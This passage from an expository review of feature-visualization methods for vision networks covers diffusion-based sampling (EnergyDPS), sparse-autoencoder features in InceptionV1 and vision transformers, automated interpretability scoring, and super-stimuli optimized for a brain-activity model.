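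VITAL would have a built-in advantage in Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer check, because it optimizes something close to what that check measures.

### Sampling images from a diffusion model

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed replacing the single best image with a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) the activation of the chosen unit. They look for a distribution q that solves

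minimize KL(q‖p), subject to E_q[ s(x) ] ≥ m

where E_q is the average over images drawn from q and m is the average activation that the researcher wants. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q departs from p. The solution is

q(x) = p(x)·e^{βs(x)} / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and a higher target m requires a larger β.

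Suppose 90% of natural images leave a unit inactive, 9% give it an activation of 2, and 1% give it an activation of 4. The formula changes the mix as follows:

| β | Activation 0 | Activation 2 | Activation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

The mix shifts smoothly toward strong activations, whereas keeping only the images above a cutoff would change it more abruptly. With a cutoff of 1, nine tenths of the remaining images would have an activation of 2, and raising the cutoff to 2.5 would remove that nine tenths at once. Zhou and colleagues argue that collections of highly activating photographs have this weakness, because many of the photographs barely pass the cutoff and a small change to it can replace them with others. They argue that activation maximization has a different weakness, because the peak it finds can be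 very unlike a typical image.

Nobody can write down p(x) for natural images, so the team used a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, adds the unit's influence at each step:

1. The diffusion model predicts what the finished image will look like.
2. The program runs this prediction through the network under study and computes the gradient of the unit's activation.
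3. The program takes the usual step toward a cleaner image and adds the gradient, multiplied by β and a step size.

The team tested this on DINOv3, a vision model that learned without labels. The units were 100 learned features of the kind described later in this section. The two rivals were MACO and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce activating images. The researchers tuned all three methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then saw four images per method for each feature, without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4:

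| Method | Human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods. But a clear image can still misrepresent what a feature responds to, and the raters weren't asked to predict how a feature would respond to a new photograph. They also didn't score top dataset examples, which had outperformed synthetic images in the Tübingen experiments. The study therefore shows that EnergyDPS makes clearer synthetic images than the other methods, but not that those images explain the features better than photographs do. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimization.

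### Does the realism come from the network?

Each method takes something different from photographs:

| Method | What it takes from photographs | What the network under study decides |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | The average strength of each frequency | Where every wave falls |
| VITAL | The distribution of activations in chosen examples | How to arrange patterns that produce those activations |
| EnergyDPS | A diffusion model's estimate of which images are likely | Which of the likely images to favor |

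MACO takes the least from natural images. Their average spectrum contains no eyes or wheels, so any eye in a MACO image came from the network, though the realistic shading around it might not have. VITAL's reference photographs do contain eyes and wheels, along with whatever else was photographed. A diffusion model can supply complete animals and their backgrounds, as the 2016 generator could.

Zhou and colleagues showed that very different natural-looking images can excite the same feature about equally. They guided the diffusion model with one feature of DINOv3 and, at the same time, with CLIP's measure of how well the image matched a fixed text prompt. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18 while the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41 and the contents changed drastically. Which image a viewer sees therefore depends on more than the feature, in this case on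 the prompt. Without a prompt, it would depend on the diffusion model's own biases.

The team acknowledges that a natural-image prior can hide unnatural-looking evidence that the model uses. In the formula for q, an image with zero probability under the prior keeps zero probability, however strongly it excites the unit. If a network has learned to respond to a faint checkerboard, a method that rules out checkerboards won't reveal it. These methods are therefore better suited to showing how a unit behaves on ordinary photographs than to searching for hidden faults.

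### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Natural-looking images don't solve the problem of polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to find better units. It is a small network that learns from another network's activations. Given a list of activations h from one layer, it approximates the list as

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

where b is a constant list, each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, and fᵢ measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers call these learned units features. There are usually several times as many features as neurons, but only a few should be active for any one input. One way to encourage this is to minimize the error of the approximation plus λΣ|fᵢ|, a penalty on the total feature activation. Another is to keep only the k largest features and set the rest to zero.

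Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents cats by the direction (1, 1), cars by (1, 0) and dogs by (0, 1). The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both cats and cars. Activations of (3, 3) could mean a cat of strength 3, or a car and a dog of strength 3 each. The penalty is 3 for the first reading and 6 for the second, so the autoencoder represents the activations as a cat.

Existing methods can visualize a feature by using fᵢ as the objective and passing the gradient back through the autoencoder and then the original network.

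### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, which the Circuits team had studied most closely. In the last two of these layers, each autoencoder had eight features for every neuron it covered. Gorton sampled ten positions from every training image, favoring those with large activations so that most of the computation didn't go to blank backgrounds.

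Some of Gorton's features closely matched the known curve-detecting neurons of mixed3b, and others responded to curves at orientations those neurons cover poorly. The evidence is good because Gorton tested the features with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as the Circuits team had done with neurons, rather than relying on how the optimized pictures looked.

The autoencoder also split some neurons that had been hard to explain. One neuron in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur. A "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations, split into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The maximum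 activation of the double-curve feature fell, while that of each single-curve feature rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends partly on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of activation for each feature, which avoids seeing only the extremes. Gorton presents the features as examples and does not measure how many of the other features are as clear.

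While making the synthetic images with Lucent, Gorton discovered that Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 had small differences from the original in one kind of normalization layer, and that these changed the network's behavior significantly. Gorton submitted a correction. Anyone who uses an uncorrected copy to check a claim from the Circuits articles may be looking at slightly different neurons from the ones the articles describe.

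### Optimized images of learned features

Optimized images of cleaner units aren't always easier to interpret. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied features in mixed4a to mixed4e, including some for animals facing left or right. The optimized images were often too abstract to interpret alone, but photographs usually made their content clear.

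Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, got a more recognizable result from a simpler case. The network was a ResNet-18 trained to tell apart ten easily distinguished classes, and the autoencoder learned from its final list of 512 activations. The program maximized

fᵢ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

where TV is total variation, and it shifted, resized and rotated the image at random between steps. For one feature, circles emerged from the noise and then took on the dimpled texture of golf balls.

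In this network a single feature dominated each class, so the picture is close to an ordinary class visualization of "golf ball". Flovik's tests of what the features do are more informative. Weakening the "church" feature's influence on the final weights reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and barely affected the other classes. Another feature responded to tower shapes in both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches mostly unaffected, a difference that no picture of the feature could have shown. The network apparently had other ways to recognize a church.

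Learned features seem to matter most for transformers. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found the six neurons that contributed most to the network's label for each. They used MACO to make an image that excited those six together, then had the network classify it. They repeated the process with six autoencoder features in place of the neurons. The table shows how often the network gave the synthetic image the same label as the photograph:

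| Network | Images from neurons | Images from features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50, trained without labels (DINO) | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, trained without labels (DINO) | 8% | 89% |

Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the way transformers mix concepts across neurons. Six neurons out of hundreds may carry little information about the class, whereas each feature specifies a pattern across all of them. This agrees with what Ghiasi's team found when they moved from lists of 768 numbers to lists of 3,072. For convolutional networks, the autoencoder made the results worse. The test also doesn't measure whether people can interpret the images, since networks label fooling images confidently too.

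### Showing patches of photographs instead

Many researchers who study learned features don't synthesize images. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers used real photographs to annotate 6,600 features by hand, from all layers of three transformers. They say in a footnote that optimized images are less effective than photographs and tend to be harder to interpret in transformers. The two studies they cite for this tested convolutional networks, so the evidence about transformers is less direct than the footnote suggests.

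Whole photographs weren't enough to explain features in early layers either, because these features are often active on only one or two patches, and a person looking at the full picture can't tell which. The team therefore also displayed the patches that activated each feature most, which clarified many early features that had seemed meaningless. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell neatly inside a single patch.

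To compare features with neurons, the researchers rated 640 displays per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or uninterpretable, without knowing which kind of unit they were seeing. Sixteen students with no background in the subject did the same. Both groups rated features as much more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some seemed to represent things that have no common name, such as the narrow space between two objects.

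The team also found curve detectors in the second layer of a transformer and confirmed them with drawn curves. Together the detectors covered all angles. This is stronger evidence that different networks learn similar features than a comparison between convolutional networks would be, because transformers and convolutional networks have so little in common.

A patch shows what was in the photograph, with no prior to add details, but it has the same limitations as other top dataset examples.

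### Measuring whether features are interpretable

The students rated whether a feature seemed interpretable, which is easier than using an interpretation to make a correct prediction. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, automated the harder test by adapting the method in which GPT-4 had explained GPT-2's neurons:

1. Divide each photograph into 16 squares and have a captioning model describe every square.
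2. Give a language model the captions from five highly activating photographs, along with the feature's activation on each square, and have it propose what the feature detects.
3. Give the language model captions from five other highly activating photographs and five random ones, and have it use the proposal to predict the activations.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

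They applied this to 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. Every autoencoder reproduced the original activations well, accounting for at least 89% of their variance, but the average correlation ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as how few features are active at once, didn't predict the new score. Neither did an existing measure of whether a feature responds to one kind of image. So a researcher who picks an autoencoder by any one of these measures can't assume its features make sense to people.

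The features may be meaningful despite their low scores, because a caption such as "brown, rough texture" may leave out the detail that matters, and either model may make mistakes. Shuffling the captions lowered the score in one setup from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions do carry some relevant information. The score also correlated at 0.62 with people's performance in a survey, but the survey covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The main comparison includes only autoencoders, so it doesn't contradict the finding that features are easier to interpret than neurons.

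### Exaggerated faces from a model of the brain

Most methods in this section add a prior or change the unit, but *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies something close to the 2017 recipe, without either change, to a model of the human brain. The model, TRIBE v2, predicts the brain activity a scanner would measure at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface. For pictures and video, it bases its predictions on the activations of V-JEPA 2, a vision transformer.

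Neuroscientists already know roughly what many brain regions respond to, so the pictures from this experiment can be checked against that knowledge, unlike those from most work on artificial networks. Earlier researchers had often used generators to synthesize images for brain regions. Bladon and Bent avoided them because a generator trained on faces might produce a face no matter what the region responds to.

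They optimized a small set of Fourier coefficients for a gray image, with the objective

(average activation in the region) − (average activation elsewhere) − λ‖z‖²

where z is the list of coefficients. The second term was necessary because the model's predictions for different regions rise and fall together. Without it, the optimizer tended to find images that excited much of the brain at once. They ran the search five times for each of seven regions, with the same settings throughout.

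For the early visual areas, the images showed small oriented edges in V1 and larger curves in V4. The images for MT, a region that responds to motion, had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the program could produce only still pictures. Those for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, contained parallel lines that didn't look like any particular place. Someone who didn't know the region's function probably wouldn't have guessed it from these images.

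The best optimized image for the face area produced a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face, and −0.020 for random noise. Bladon and Bent call the optimized images super-stimuli because they activate the model's face area about four times as strongly as the photograph does, even though they don't depict a face any better.

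The ratio comes from a single photograph, and some other face would probably have scored higher. Even so, the activation clearly doesn't measure how much an image resembles a face. Among the five images for the face area, the one with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. Allowing color raised the activation only from 0.339 to 0.343 but covered the face with fine pink and green texture.

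The pair therefore recommend choosing images by eye from several runs instead of taking the one with the highest score, and their published set includes the clearest face they had ever obtained. Choosing by eye is reasonable for illustrating a preference that neuroscientists have already established, but if a unit's preference is unknown, it would let researchers pick the image that best fits their guess.

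The images can also exaggerate mistakes in the model. The image made for V3 excited the model's V4 more than its V3, which may reflect how V-JEPA 2 represents images rather than how the brain does. Bladon and Bent did not test whether an optimized face would also excite a person's face area four times as strongly as a photograph. That would require showing both to people in a scanner, which they left for future work.
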